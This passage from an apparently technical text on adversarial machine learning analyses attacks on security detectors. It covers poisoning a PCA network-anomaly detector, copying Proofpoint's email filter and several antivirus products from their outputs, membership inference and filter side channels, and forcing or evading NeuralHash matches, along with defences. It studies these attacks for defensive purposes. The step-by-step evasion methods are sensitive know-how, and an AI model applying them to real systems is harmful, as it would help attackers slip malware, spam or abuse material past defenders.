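where *Q* is the threshold. A flood usually has a large residual because it adds traffic to one route without the changes that normally accompany a rise there. The detector needs no labels, and it retrains every week on the previous week's traffic.

### An example with two links

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, and the detector keeps one principal component, which is a line on a graph of B's traffic against A's. Link A carries 22 units in busy time slots and 10 in quiet ones, and half the slots are busy. Link B always carries 10 units, so the component is the horizontal line through all the points. The detector flags any slot more than 17 units from this line, so a flood that adds 20 units to link B would raise an alert.

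The attacker starts a week early:

1. In every busy slot, the attacker sends 16 units of chaff over link B. These slots are 16 units from the line, so the detector does not flag them and they stay in the training data.
2. The detector retrains. Its training points are now (22, 26) and (10, 10), and the line through them rises four units for every three on link A.
3. The attacker stops the chaff and sends the 20-unit flood. In a busy slot, link B carries 30 units, which is 4 above the new line, and the shortest distance to the line is 2.4. In a quiet slot the flood is still 20 units above the line, but the line is now so steep that the shortest distance is 12.

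The detector misses the flood in both cases. PCA captures variation, and the chaff made link B vary a great deal. The example exaggerates the amount of chaff, which raises link B's average traffic by 80%. A real detector would also recalculate its threshold when it retrained.

### Three attackers

In the experiments, the attacker controlled computers or routers at one node and could add traffic but not delay or remove it. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the attacks on SpamBayes, in which the attacker wrote a small number of training emails in full. The network attacker could affect every training example, but only by adding to traffic that other people had created.

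Rubinstein and colleagues compared three levels of knowledge. The uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The locally informed attacker can see the current traffic *y* on the link where the chaff enters the network, and adds

chaff = (max{0, *y* − *α*})^*θ*,

where *α* is usually the link's average traffic and *θ* controls the strength of the attack. This attacker sends nothing when the link is quiet and most when it is busiest. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of how much damage this kind of poisoning could do.

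The researchers trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the week's 2,016 time slots, about 290,000 floods in all, and poisoned one flow at a time. The miss rates were as follows:

| Attacker | Miss rate with 10% more traffic on the affected links |
|---|---|
| No poisoning | 3.67% |
| Uninformed | Lowest of the three attackers |
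| Locally informed | 28% |
| Globally informed | 38% |

The globally informed attacker could reach 90% with about 30% more traffic, although an operator would probably notice the increase. This attacker could add chaff anywhere but did best by adding it only along the route of the planned flood. The locally informed attacker had much less information but also added chaff only along that route, which helps to explain why the gap between the two attackers was fairly small.

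Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker with a 28% chance of success can try again. But the detector would still catch 72% of the floods, and an operator who saw one might investigate the route before the next. Poisoning is more useful for widening the attacker's choice of targets. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) measured how much each unit of flood traffic adds to the residual. Without poisoning, only the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were very vulnerable, so most attackers would have needed luck for their target to be one of them.

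Keeping more principal components does not solve the problem, according to *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). If the chaff varies enough, its route may become one of the extra components.

The poisoned detector also raised fewer false alarms because it accepted more kinds of traffic as normal, so an operator might mistake the damage for an improvement. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector's ROC curve was close to that of random guessing.

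### Adding chaff gradually

Suddenly adding a lot of extra traffic, called chaff, could expose the attacker, or fail because the detector removes any time slots it has flagged before it retrains. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tested an attack called Boiling Frog, which starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Each retrained detector accepts slightly more chaff than the last, so the attacker can send more the following week.

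They tried four schedules, in which average traffic on the affected links grew by a factor of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15 each week. With a factor of 1.15, the miss rate rose from 3.67% to more than 70% in three weeks. With 1.05, it reached 50% in the same time. Nelson reports that with 1.02, the miss rate had passed 50% after ten weeks. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff under the three slower schedules. Under the fastest, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the poisoning had lowered the rejection rate to about 5% as well.

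A single week of poisoning needed about 18% more traffic to reach a miss rate of 50%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the gradual attacker ends up adding almost as much traffic. The main advantage of the gradual attack is that traffic changes little from one week to the next.

The comparison is also rough because the two experiments used different data. Real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack, so the researchers tested the gradual attack on artificial traffic with stable weekly patterns. They argued that this made the detector's task easier, which made its failure stronger evidence of a weakness. But on a real network, ordinary changes in traffic could hide the chaff or undo some of its effect.

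How far an attacker can move a detector depends partly on how the detector learns. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies a simpler detector that flags points too far from the centre of its past data. The paper derives an optimal poisoning attack and mathematical bounds on the attack's effectiveness under different conditions. A defender could use such bounds to estimate how much poisoning to expect from an attacker with given resources, which an experiment with four schedules cannot establish.

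### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by variance, which squares each value's distance from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate the result. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For example, the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.6 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the standard deviation rises to about 22.6, but the MAD is still 1. Attackers need to control about half the data to move the MAD as far as they like.

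The new detector, ANTIDOTE, searches for directions with a large median absolute deviation and uses a form of median as the centre of the data. No efficient method finds the best directions exactly, so ANTIDOTE tries a grid of possible directions and repeatedly refines the best one. It also sets its threshold with a Laplace distribution, fitted using medians, instead of the normal distribution assumed by the original formula. Real residuals included more extreme values than a normal distribution allows for. With ANTIDOTE's directions, the old formula would therefore have set the threshold far too low and flagged too much ordinary traffic. The Laplace distribution allows for more extreme values.

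Nelson found that ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector at any level of chaff. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, its miss rate would be around 14%, still well above the rate without poisoning. The difference between the detectors was larger against gradual poisoning. ANTIDOTE's miss rate was still below 20% after ten weeks under the two slowest schedules. Under the two fastest, it peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE classified more of the growing chaff as abnormal and excluded it from training.

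Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE's average area under the ROC curve was slightly lower than the original detector's, but with only 5% chaff it was already higher. The original detector still did slightly better on some flows at 10% chaff, but both detectors worked very well on those.

Random chaff, the weakest attack on the original detector, was no less effective against ANTIDOTE. It shifts roughly half the training data by the same amount, and a median cannot separate the genuine half from the shifted half. The attacker in the two-link example also changed half the slots, so ANTIDOTE would not have helped there.

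### Measuring resistance to evasion

A miss rate is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other, and poisoning can change both. A tester should therefore choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and set each detector's threshold to match it. The measure of integrity is then the highest miss rate that an attacker with stated powers can cause at that threshold. Because a tester can try only some of the possible attacks, the measured rate may be lower than the true maximum.

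A test should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Huang and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which warns against relying on secrets that an opponent may discover. They also warn that assuming the attacker knows everything, including all the training data, can make a test too pessimistic. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the algorithm and the defence but limit access to data.

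The ANTIDOTE study met only part of this standard. Its ROC curves compare the detectors at every false-positive rate, but the researchers designed the globally informed attack for the original PCA detector, and it was the least effective of the three against ANTIDOTE. An attack designed for ANTIDOTE might do much better, and Nelson left the worst case open. The false-positive rates may also be too low, because the researchers left out the time slots that differed most from each flow's usual pattern, some of which were probably harmless.

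Recent tests of malware detectors mostly study attacks at deployment time rather than poisoning. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware every month, at three false-positive rates. One attacker knew the whole model and could slightly change the numbers it received as input. The other could only query the model for scores and had to alter real programs without breaking them. Against the undefended detector, the first attacker succeeded every time and the second 13% of the time.

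Training the detector on altered examples reduced these success rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%. But defences against one attacker gave no protection against the other, so a low miss rate in a test is weak evidence of how well the detector will handle other attacks. A more thorough defence against the second attacker reduced that attacker's success rate to 3.2%, but it also cut the detection of unaltered malware by 32–44% and took about 77 times as much computation to train.

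Another approach is to design a detector so that some attacks cannot work. Attackers often disguise malware by adding harmless-looking content, because removing parts could break it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents an Android malware detector whose score can never fall when someone adds content to an app. For each of many learned signals, the detector keeps only the highest value found in the app, and it combines these values so that a higher one never lowers the total score. An app that scores above the detection threshold therefore stays above it after additions, whatever false-positive rate the operator has chosen.

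In tests covering 30 months of apps, with regular retraining, none of five types of attack evaded Herzog and colleagues' detector, even though one of the attackers knew the model and had adapted to its design. Earlier detectors with the same guarantee were less accurate because they could not treat harmless features as evidence that an app was safe, and one lost about 13% of its detection rate. The newer detector largely avoids this loss because it can still learn from harmless features when it computes the signals.

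The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or obscure parts of an app, and it would not stop someone from adding content to a harmless app to get it flagged. Poisoning could not remove the guarantee, which is part of the design, but could still train the detector to give certain malware a low score from the start. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes a related design that uses examples of past attacks to learn which features an attacker can change, so its protection depends on how well those examples represent future attacks.

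If a detector retrains, its drift detector (the software that decides when the data has changed) also needs testing. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone could miss a weakness in the system that keeps it up to date.

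## Copying an email filter from the scores it reveals

Many of the attacks described so far are more effective when the attacker knows how the detector works. Snort's rules were public, but the workings of most commercial detectors are secret. In 2019, the security consultants Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed that an outsider could learn a lot about Proofpoint's email filter because it wrote its scores into the emails it checked. They trained a substitute model on these scores and used it to find words that the real filter scored favourably.

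### The Proofpoint case

Every email carries headers, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint's filter added a header containing several spam scores. Landers and Pearce (2019) presented their work on this filter in *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019. They also published their code, which *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes as a way of "stealing scored datasets" and building a copy of the model.

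MITRE breaks the attack into steps:

1. The researchers discovered the scores in the headers.
2. They sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores.
3. They chose one score, called "mlxlogscore", because it was related to the filter's other scores for spam and phishing. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails.
4. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email.
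5. They searched the substitute for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones.
6. They used these findings to write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter.

The researchers carried out the fourth and fifth steps on their own computers, where Proofpoint could not observe them. The substitute also revealed words that a spammer would have been unlikely to guess, such as "tyson", which has no obvious connection with safe email. MITRE reports that the emails bypassed the filter, but not how many got through or how closely the substitute matched the original.

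The US vulnerability database listed the problem on 30 March 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) warns that an attacker could use a copied model to help deliver malicious emails. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the danger was small because the score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine behind it played no part in detecting malware. The company also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient.

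If that is right, a good score did not guarantee delivery, and customers who relied on the older engine alone were most at risk. Frequent updates protect the filter only if they change the scoring patterns the attacker has learned. A new rule against one spam campaign, for example, may not change how the word "calculation" affects the score.

Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It recorded a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability, although the purpose of the copy was to get harmful emails past the filter. It also acknowledged in the rating that working attack code existed.

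An outsider could obtain the scores without an account at the target company. If someone wrote to a nonexistent address, a mail server behind the filter might return the message with the header still attached. Proofpoint therefore advised customers to reject mail for unknown recipients before it reached that server. Customers could also remove the header. This would not weaken the filter, but analysts and programs that handled the message later would no longer see how the filter had scored it.

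### Measuring a copy

Pearce and Landers's attack was a form of model extraction, also called model stealing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) defines this as an attack on confidentiality that approximates a model's behaviour or obtains information about its design or parameters. Other confidentiality attacks, such as membership inference, target data, and some use a detector's verdicts to learn facts about its users.

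An attacker can copy a model exactly if it is simple enough. If a filter's score is a starting value plus a fixed weight for each word in the email, an empty email's score is the starting value, and subtracting that from the score of a one-word email gives the word's weight. An attacker who could see exact scores would need 10,001 emails to recover all the weights for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Attackers who copy more complicated models usually only approximate them.

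The usual measure of success is agreement, or fidelity:

agreement = test inputs on which copy and original give the same verdict ÷ all test inputs.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) distinguishes a copy's agreement with the original detector from its accuracy, which is how often its verdicts are correct. A company that wants to sell a stolen detector cares mostly about accuracy, but an attacker who wants to evade the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

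Like accuracy, agreement can be high even for a program that never flags anything. It can also be high between two good but unrelated detectors. If each is correct on 97% of files, they must agree on at least 94%.

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send to the original. *PRADA* (2018) gives three reasons to keep it small: to avoid detection, to save money when the service charges per query, and to need fewer realistic inputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared published attacks with what practitioners said their systems allowed. The attacks in most of the 40 papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but practitioners reported limits in this range less often than lower or higher ones.

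### Copying malware detectors from yes-or-no answers

An attacker can sometimes copy a filter from its verdicts alone, so removing the scores may not prevent copying. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, copied three public malware classifiers and four commercial antivirus products using only the answers "malicious" and "harmless". They allowed 25,000 queries for the classifiers. They started with a small set of files, trained a copy, and then repeatedly queried files the copy was uncertain about. The answers for these files are the most informative because they show where the original separates the two classes.

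The choice of queries strongly affected how closely a copy matched the original. A copy of one classifier, built from decision trees, agreed with it 90.8% of the time after 25,000 random queries and 97.3% after the same number of chosen ones. Without this selection, even 200,000 queries gave only 95.9% agreement. For comparison, the original was trained on 600,000 labelled files.

The best copies agreed with the three classifiers on 97.8% to 99.1% of files. Rigaki and Garcia measured this with thresholds that kept false-positive rates at 1% or below, since nobody would use an antivirus product that often blocks harmless programs. Their best design had the advantage of receiving each file's true label as an extra input. An attacker may well know these labels, but a copy that needs them cannot work as a malware detector itself. When the researchers attacked two of the classifiers with files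 from a different collection, the best agreement fell to about 96%, at much higher false-positive rates.

Fewer than 4,000 queries were enough to copy the antivirus products with up to 99% agreement. The copies were less useful for evasion. Malware the researchers altered to fool a copy often got past two of the products, but none of the copies worked well against the other two. Testing the altered malware directly on the original product succeeded more often, but it was slow and, when the product was online, easy to detect.

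In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of 11 antivirus products to predict both the verdict and the bytes responsible for it. They found these bytes by overwriting parts of a file and rescanning it, the same kind of search that had located fragments for triggering antivirus engines. The copies agreed with the products 97.4% of the time on average, compared with 94.7% and 94.5% for Rigaki and Garcia's two designs on the same data.

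The result for F-Prot shows that the copies learned more than how to recognise malware, because F-Prot's copy also reproduced most of its mistakes. F-Prot was correct on only 66.2% of the test files, so a perfect malware detector would have agreed with it on only that share. The copy agreed with F-Prot on 97.9% of the files and was correct on 65.7%.

Attackers can use this knowledge to cause false positives as well as to evade detection. When Yang and colleagues inserted the predicted byte sequences into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products raised false alarms on an average of 81% of the altered programs. The study covers only scans of files that are not running, so a product might still recognise evasive malware by its behaviour.

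This attack needs far more queries. Copying one product takes about 67 scans for each of 100,000 malicious training files, or roughly 6.7 million scans in total. The researchers could do this because they ran the products on their own computers, with no limit on scans.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

A spam filter trained on a company's mail may reveal whether a particular email was in its training data. Learning that the company's mail included a message about a secret merger could by itself be valuable to an attacker. This attack, called membership inference, often works because models tend to be more confident, or more often correct, on examples they were trained on.

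In the standard test, researchers include a record in the training set with 50% probability, and the attacker guesses whether they did. A true positive here is a training record that the attacker correctly identifies, and a false positive is any other record that the attacker mistakes for one. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, stress that an attacker needs a low false-positive rate, because most records anyone might test were never in the training data.

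Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate emails, of which 1,000 were in the training set:

| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| B | 10% | 0.01% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |

In the standard test, attack A would be right 70% of the time and attack B only 55%, but only B gives the attacker reliable information. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

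### When a filter's verdict reveals private data

A filter can leak information even if the model behind it does not. Attackers often probe a model by sending many slightly different versions of the same image. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a defence that stores a fingerprint of every submitted image and rejects new images that closely resemble earlier ones. It compares images from all users to stop attackers from evading detection by spreading their queries over several accounts.

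This lets anyone check whether somebody else has submitted a particular image. The attacker submits the same image, and a rejection means that the filter has probably seen it before. In a test with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, the attack identified every image correctly. (Fingerprints can also reveal something about an image's contents, as the NeuralHash case shows.)

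Filters on a model's output can leak training data in a similar way. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had an optional filter that blocked code matching its training data. Any code Copilot produced with the filter on was therefore probably not in that data. Debenedetti and colleagues tested code from different dates and inferred that GitHub had last collected training data around October 2021.

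They also simulated a filter meant to protect 1,000 secret cryptographic keys by including them on its list of blocked text. They recovered about 90% of the keys by observing what the filter blocked, using around 340,000 queries on average. The language model had never trained on these keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter.

### Hiding or rounding scores

Hiding scores makes extraction harder, because an attacker who sees only verdicts can tell whether a change to the input crossed the threshold but not how much it affected the score. But the antivirus experiments show that an attacker can build a close copy from verdicts alone. Hiding scores also hinders analysts, who use them to decide which alerts to examine first. A company could reduce this problem by keeping scores in an internal log and removing them from messages that leave its network.

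Rounding preserves some of this information for both analysts and attackers. Suppose a filter rounds its scores to the nearest 100, and adding a certain word always lowers the exact score by 40. Across many emails with evenly spread scores, the word will lower the rounded score by 100 in about 40% of cases and leave it unchanged in the rest, so the average drop is still 40. With 100 pairs of emails, an attacker could usually estimate that drop to within 10 points. Rounding increases the number of queries an attacker needs, but the filter still reveals the word's effect.

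The defender could instead give false answers to suspicious queries. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes doing this when the model's low confidence indicates that an input is unlike the training data. An attacker who trains on the false answers gets a poor copy. The method assumes that the attacker has few realistic inputs, but malware authors have plenty. It is also risky for a security product, because customers need correct answers about new kinds of malware, which may also be unlike the training data.

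### Limiting queries and watching for probing

A limit on queries works best when the owner controls access to the detector. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker with one account would need 25 days to send the 25,000 queries in Rigaki and Garcia's experiments, but using 25 accounts would reduce that to one day. The same limit would also slow an analyst who has to check 5,000 files after an intrusion. Email is harder to restrict, because every incoming message is a query and a strict limit would delay legitimate mail. A limit on an online service doesn't protect a product that works offline on the attacker's computer.

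A defender can look for suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. *MalProtect* (2023) does this for malware detectors, but mainly to stop attackers who keep adjusting a file until it passes. An attacker who has already built a substitute can make these adjustments offline. Debenedetti and colleagues found that none of the existing defences against extraction combined queries from different users, so attackers could avoid them by using several accounts. Combining the queries would prevent this but could expose what other users had submitted. The researchers suggest rejecting an input only after a random number of similar ones, which would make a single rejection harder to interpret, but they did not test this.

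Another option is to make copies go out of date. Yang and colleagues retested their copies of seven products after seven months of updates, and the copies' average agreement with the products had fallen only from 97.5% to 95.9%. They suggest updating signatures more often, or choosing at random between several sets of detection patterns. More frequent updates leave less time to check new signatures for false alarms. If the patterns are chosen at random, the same file might pass one scan and fail the next, which would make alerts harder to investigate.

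### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the trained model. During training, the software usually caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. The guarantee compares two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. For any set *O* of possible trained models,

*P*(training on *D* gives a model in *O*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(training on *D*′ gives a model in *O*) + *δ*.

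A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a very small allowance for exceptions. The same formula limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a *δ* of 0.00001, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of training records if *ε* is 1, and about 2% if *ε* is 3.

The noise usually makes the detector less accurate, especially on rare kinds of input, so it may miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. The guarantee protects only individual records, so a project name that appears in hundreds of a company's emails can still influence the filter. It also doesn't prevent model extraction, because an attacker can copy a detector's rule without learning about any single record.

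The guarantee can also fail if the owner filters the data before training. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a system that removed near-duplicate images and then trained with differential privacy. They added 256 near-duplicates of one target image, so the target's presence determined whether many other images stayed in the training set. When the calculation for the training step alone gave an *ε* of 1, the true value for the whole system was at least 7.5. At that value, the formula sets no useful limit on an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

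Defences against poisoning can cause the same problem. For example, if a malware detector's training set has a limit on near-identical files, how one file is treated depends on the others. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated data. For the privacy guarantee to be valid, the owner has to include the filtering step in the calculation.

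## NeuralHash: one image detector attacked for all three objectives

Pearce and Landers had to train a substitute for the email filter they attacked, but outsiders could study NeuralHash, Apple's software for recognising copies of an image, directly because Apple had already installed a version on its customers' computers. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos uploaded to its iCloud storage service. Researchers soon showed they could make harmless photos match a list of hashes, change a photo's hash so that it no longer matched, and infer something about a photo's content from its hash. Apple never put the system into service, so all these results come from laboratory tests.

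### From a photo to 96 bits

Unlike the cryptographic hashes on antivirus companies' lists of clean files, a perceptual hash should stay the same when the file changes but the image looks the same. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white copy, which have identical hashes.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how NeuralHash works:

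1. The software resizes the image to 360 × 360 pixels.
2. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns the pixels into 128 numbers, the image's features.
3. A fixed table of numbers defines 96 hyperplanes, each of which cuts the 128-dimensional space of possible features in two.
4. Each hyperplane supplies one bit of the hash, depending on which side of it the features lie.

The software calculates *y*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ · *z*, where *z* is the list of features and *b*ᵢ is the direction perpendicular to hyperplane *i*. It sets bit *i* to 1 if *y*ᵢ is positive and to 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two features and three hyperplanes, with *b*₁ = (1, 0), *b*₂ = (0, 1) and *b*₃ = (1, −1). An image with features (3, 1) gives the values 3, 1 and 2, so its hash is 111. An image with features (1, 2) gives 1, 2 and −1, so its hash is 110.

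Apple trained the network to give an image and an altered copy of it similar features, and to give different images very different ones. Similar images therefore lie on the same side of most hyperplanes. Ideally they lie on the same side of all of them, because the planned system counted a photo as a match only if all 96 bits equalled those of a listed hash. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post from August 2021, points out that different devices can produce slightly different hashes for the same photo because they round numbers differently. Apple would therefore have had to make the results consistent or list every variant.

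### The match threshold and the checks behind it

A single match would not have led to a report. In a review of possible threats to the plan, Apple (2021) described these steps:

1. The phone compares each photo's hash with an encrypted list before uploading the photo to iCloud. The list contains only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, have supplied independently.
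2. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a small copy of the image. The phone itself does not learn whether the photo matched.
3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account has more than 30 matches.
4. A second perceptual hash, which runs on Apple's servers, checks the small copies against the known material.
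5. Apple's reviewers look at the copies that pass. If they confirm that the images are CSAM, they disable the account and report it to a child safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The third step uses threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. Phones would also have sent some fake vouchers so Apple could not count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

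Apple chose the threshold to prevent accidental reports. When it compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's hashes, it found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and looked for a threshold that would keep the probability of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent, a threshold of 30 meets that target for libraries of up to about six million photos.

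Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed. Apple had also tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography without a false match, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a false-match rate of six in a million for such images. Even at that rate, the threshold would meet Apple's target for a library of about a million photos. The assumption that false matches are independent is a more serious weakness. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical photos could get 40 false matches from a single scene, and an attacker can deliberately produce any number of them.

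### Forcing harmless images to match

In mid-August 2021, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a version of NeuralHash reconstructed from Apple's software. Within hours, someone else had produced a collision, a pair of clearly different images with the same hash. Apple told the news site Motherboard that the reconstructed version was a generic one, not the final one, and that the algorithm was never meant to be secret. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

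Struppek and colleagues measured how reliably an attacker could force them. They had no access to the real list, so they made a substitute from the hashes of 20,580 photos of dogs. They then tried to give each of 10,000 other photos a hash from this list:

1. They calculated the photo's hash and chose the listed hash that differed from it in the fewest bits.
2. They used the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the values *y*ᵢ, to adjust the photo.
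3. They repeated the adjustment until all 96 bits matched, or gave up after 10,000 steps.

With *s*ᵢ equal to 1 if the target's bit *i* is 1, and to −1 if it is 0, each step aimed to reduce

(1 ÷ 96) × the sum of max{0, −*s*ᵢ*y*ᵢ} − 100 × similarity to the original photo.

The first term is zero when every value has the right sign. The second term penalizes visible changes, measured by a standard similarity index on which identical images score 1.

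The attack succeeded for 90.81% of the photos, after an average of 1,190 steps. The altered photos had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals. Most had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

The large list made the task easier. If hashes were random, the closest of the 20,580 listed hashes would differ from a photo's own hash in about 28 bits, compared with about 48 for a single given hash. An attacker who knew only a few listed hashes would have to change the photos more and might fail more often.

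Access to the network also mattered. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) attacked NeuralHash using only the hashes it returned. They found that as one image fades into another, the hash changes at a fairly steady rate from the first image's to the second's. By blending images from a collection of 250, they produced hashes much closer to a chosen target than expected by chance, but no exact collisions.

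### How much work a flood would create

Struppek and colleagues warn that an attacker could distribute colliding images across many devices and cause enough false alarms to overload the detection system, including any human reviewers. They demonstrated the collisions but did not flood a live system. Whether such an attack would work depends on the match threshold, the second hash and the secrecy of the hash list.

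An attacker would need 31 colliding images to push one account past the threshold, which means starting with about 34 ordinary photos at the measured success rate. The same 31 images could be reused for every account, so getting them into accounts is harder than producing them. If one recipient in 100 saves them all to iCloud, the attacker would have to send them to a million strangers to flag 10,000 accounts. An attacker who only wants to waste reviewers' time could instead open accounts and upload the images directly.

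Suppose that 10,000 accounts each contain 31 such images, and that a reviewer spends ten seconds on each image. If a share *p* of the images passes the second hash, the work in hours is

10,000 × 31 × *p* × 10 ÷ 3,600.

| Share of colliding images that pass the second hash | Images to review | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| All (no second hash) | 310,000 | about 861 hours |
| One in ten | 31,000 | about 86 hours |
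| One in a million | fewer than one on average | almost none |

Without the second hash, the flood would take more than 100 eight-hour days to review, and genuine cases would wait or go unread, as in the alert floods against Snort. Reviewers could cut this time considerably by dismissing an account after a few obviously harmless images. With a good second hash, hardly anything would reach them.

The attacker can't calculate gradients for a secret algorithm on Apple's servers, but that alone doesn't guarantee the result in the last row. Educated Guesswork stresses that the second hash helps only if its errors are independent of NeuralHash's, and suggests that Apple publish statistics on how far the two overlap. A second network trained in a similar way might respond to some of the same alterations. In the extreme case, a cryptographic hash of the NeuralHash value would be useless as a second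 check. Its output would look different, but any two images that collide under NeuralHash would also collide under it.

Struppek and colleagues also considered a second hash on the server, but objected that the provider would need to be able to decrypt users' images. Apple's plan partly avoided this, since its servers could open only the small copies of matching photos, and only in accounts above the threshold. But a flood would have given Apple access to those copies for 10,000 accounts that contained nothing illegal.

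The secrecy of the list is a weaker obstacle. Anyone with a listed image and a copy of NeuralHash can calculate the image's hash, though possessing the image is a serious crime. The attacker would need at least one such hash, and perhaps 31 different ones. The phone doesn't reveal whether a photo matched, so the attacker couldn't check which hashes were on the list. If only half of the hashes were on it, the attacker would need about 62 images per account on average.

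Even if a flood got through, it would be hard to sustain. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Motherboard that colliding images could only annoy Apple's reviewers until Apple added a filter to remove them. He is probably right if the attacker reuses the same 31 images. A new set for each of the 10,000 accounts would be harder to filter, but would require about 341,000 source photos.

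The flooding argument is therefore weak against the full system Apple described, as long as the second hash is reasonably independent. It is much stronger against a simpler system that sends every match to a reviewer. In that system, each of the same 310,000 images would cause an alert, and an attacker would not need to put 31 of them in one account.

### Making a listed image stop matching

In an integrity attack, the attacker alters a listed image so that its hash changes, which requires no knowledge of the list. Struppek and colleagues again used the network's gradients, this time to change the hashes of ordinary photos. When they could alter any part of the photo, at least one bit of the hash changed in all 10,000 cases, after about five steps on average. When they could alter only the edges of objects, they succeeded for 99.95% of photos. A third version, which altered as few pixels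 as possible, succeeded for 98.21% and changed 21.5 pixels on average.

Bhatia and Meng achieved a similar result without access to the network by blending a little of an unrelated image into the original. A blend of 95% petrol pump and 5% cassette player looked like the original pump but had a different hash. The method worked on all 10,000 pairs of images they tried, although a few results were visibly altered because the second image was a poor choice.

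An attacker may not need any special software at all. Struppek and colleagues applied ordinary edits to nearly 1.3 million photos and measured how many of the 96 bits changed:

| Edit | Average share of bits changed | Approximate number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 92 | 2% | 2 |
| Rotation by one degree | just over 5% | 5 |
| Shift of 32 pixels sideways and down | 11% | 11 |
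| Mirroring left to right | 29% | 28 |
| Turning upside down by mirroring | 37% | 36 |
| Doubling the contrast | 37% | 36 |

Mirroring is particularly convenient because the recipient can reverse it without losing detail. The defender could also check a mirrored copy of each photo, but would then have to calculate twice as many hashes. Struppek and colleagues suggest training the network on altered images, but expect attackers would still find changes that work.

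Evading Apple's planned system was even easier than this, because it checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud. Educated Guesswork notes that anyone worried about detection could turn off uploads. The system could therefore catch people who did not know about it or did not bother to avoid it, but it was unlikely to stop a determined offender.

### Exact matches and near matches

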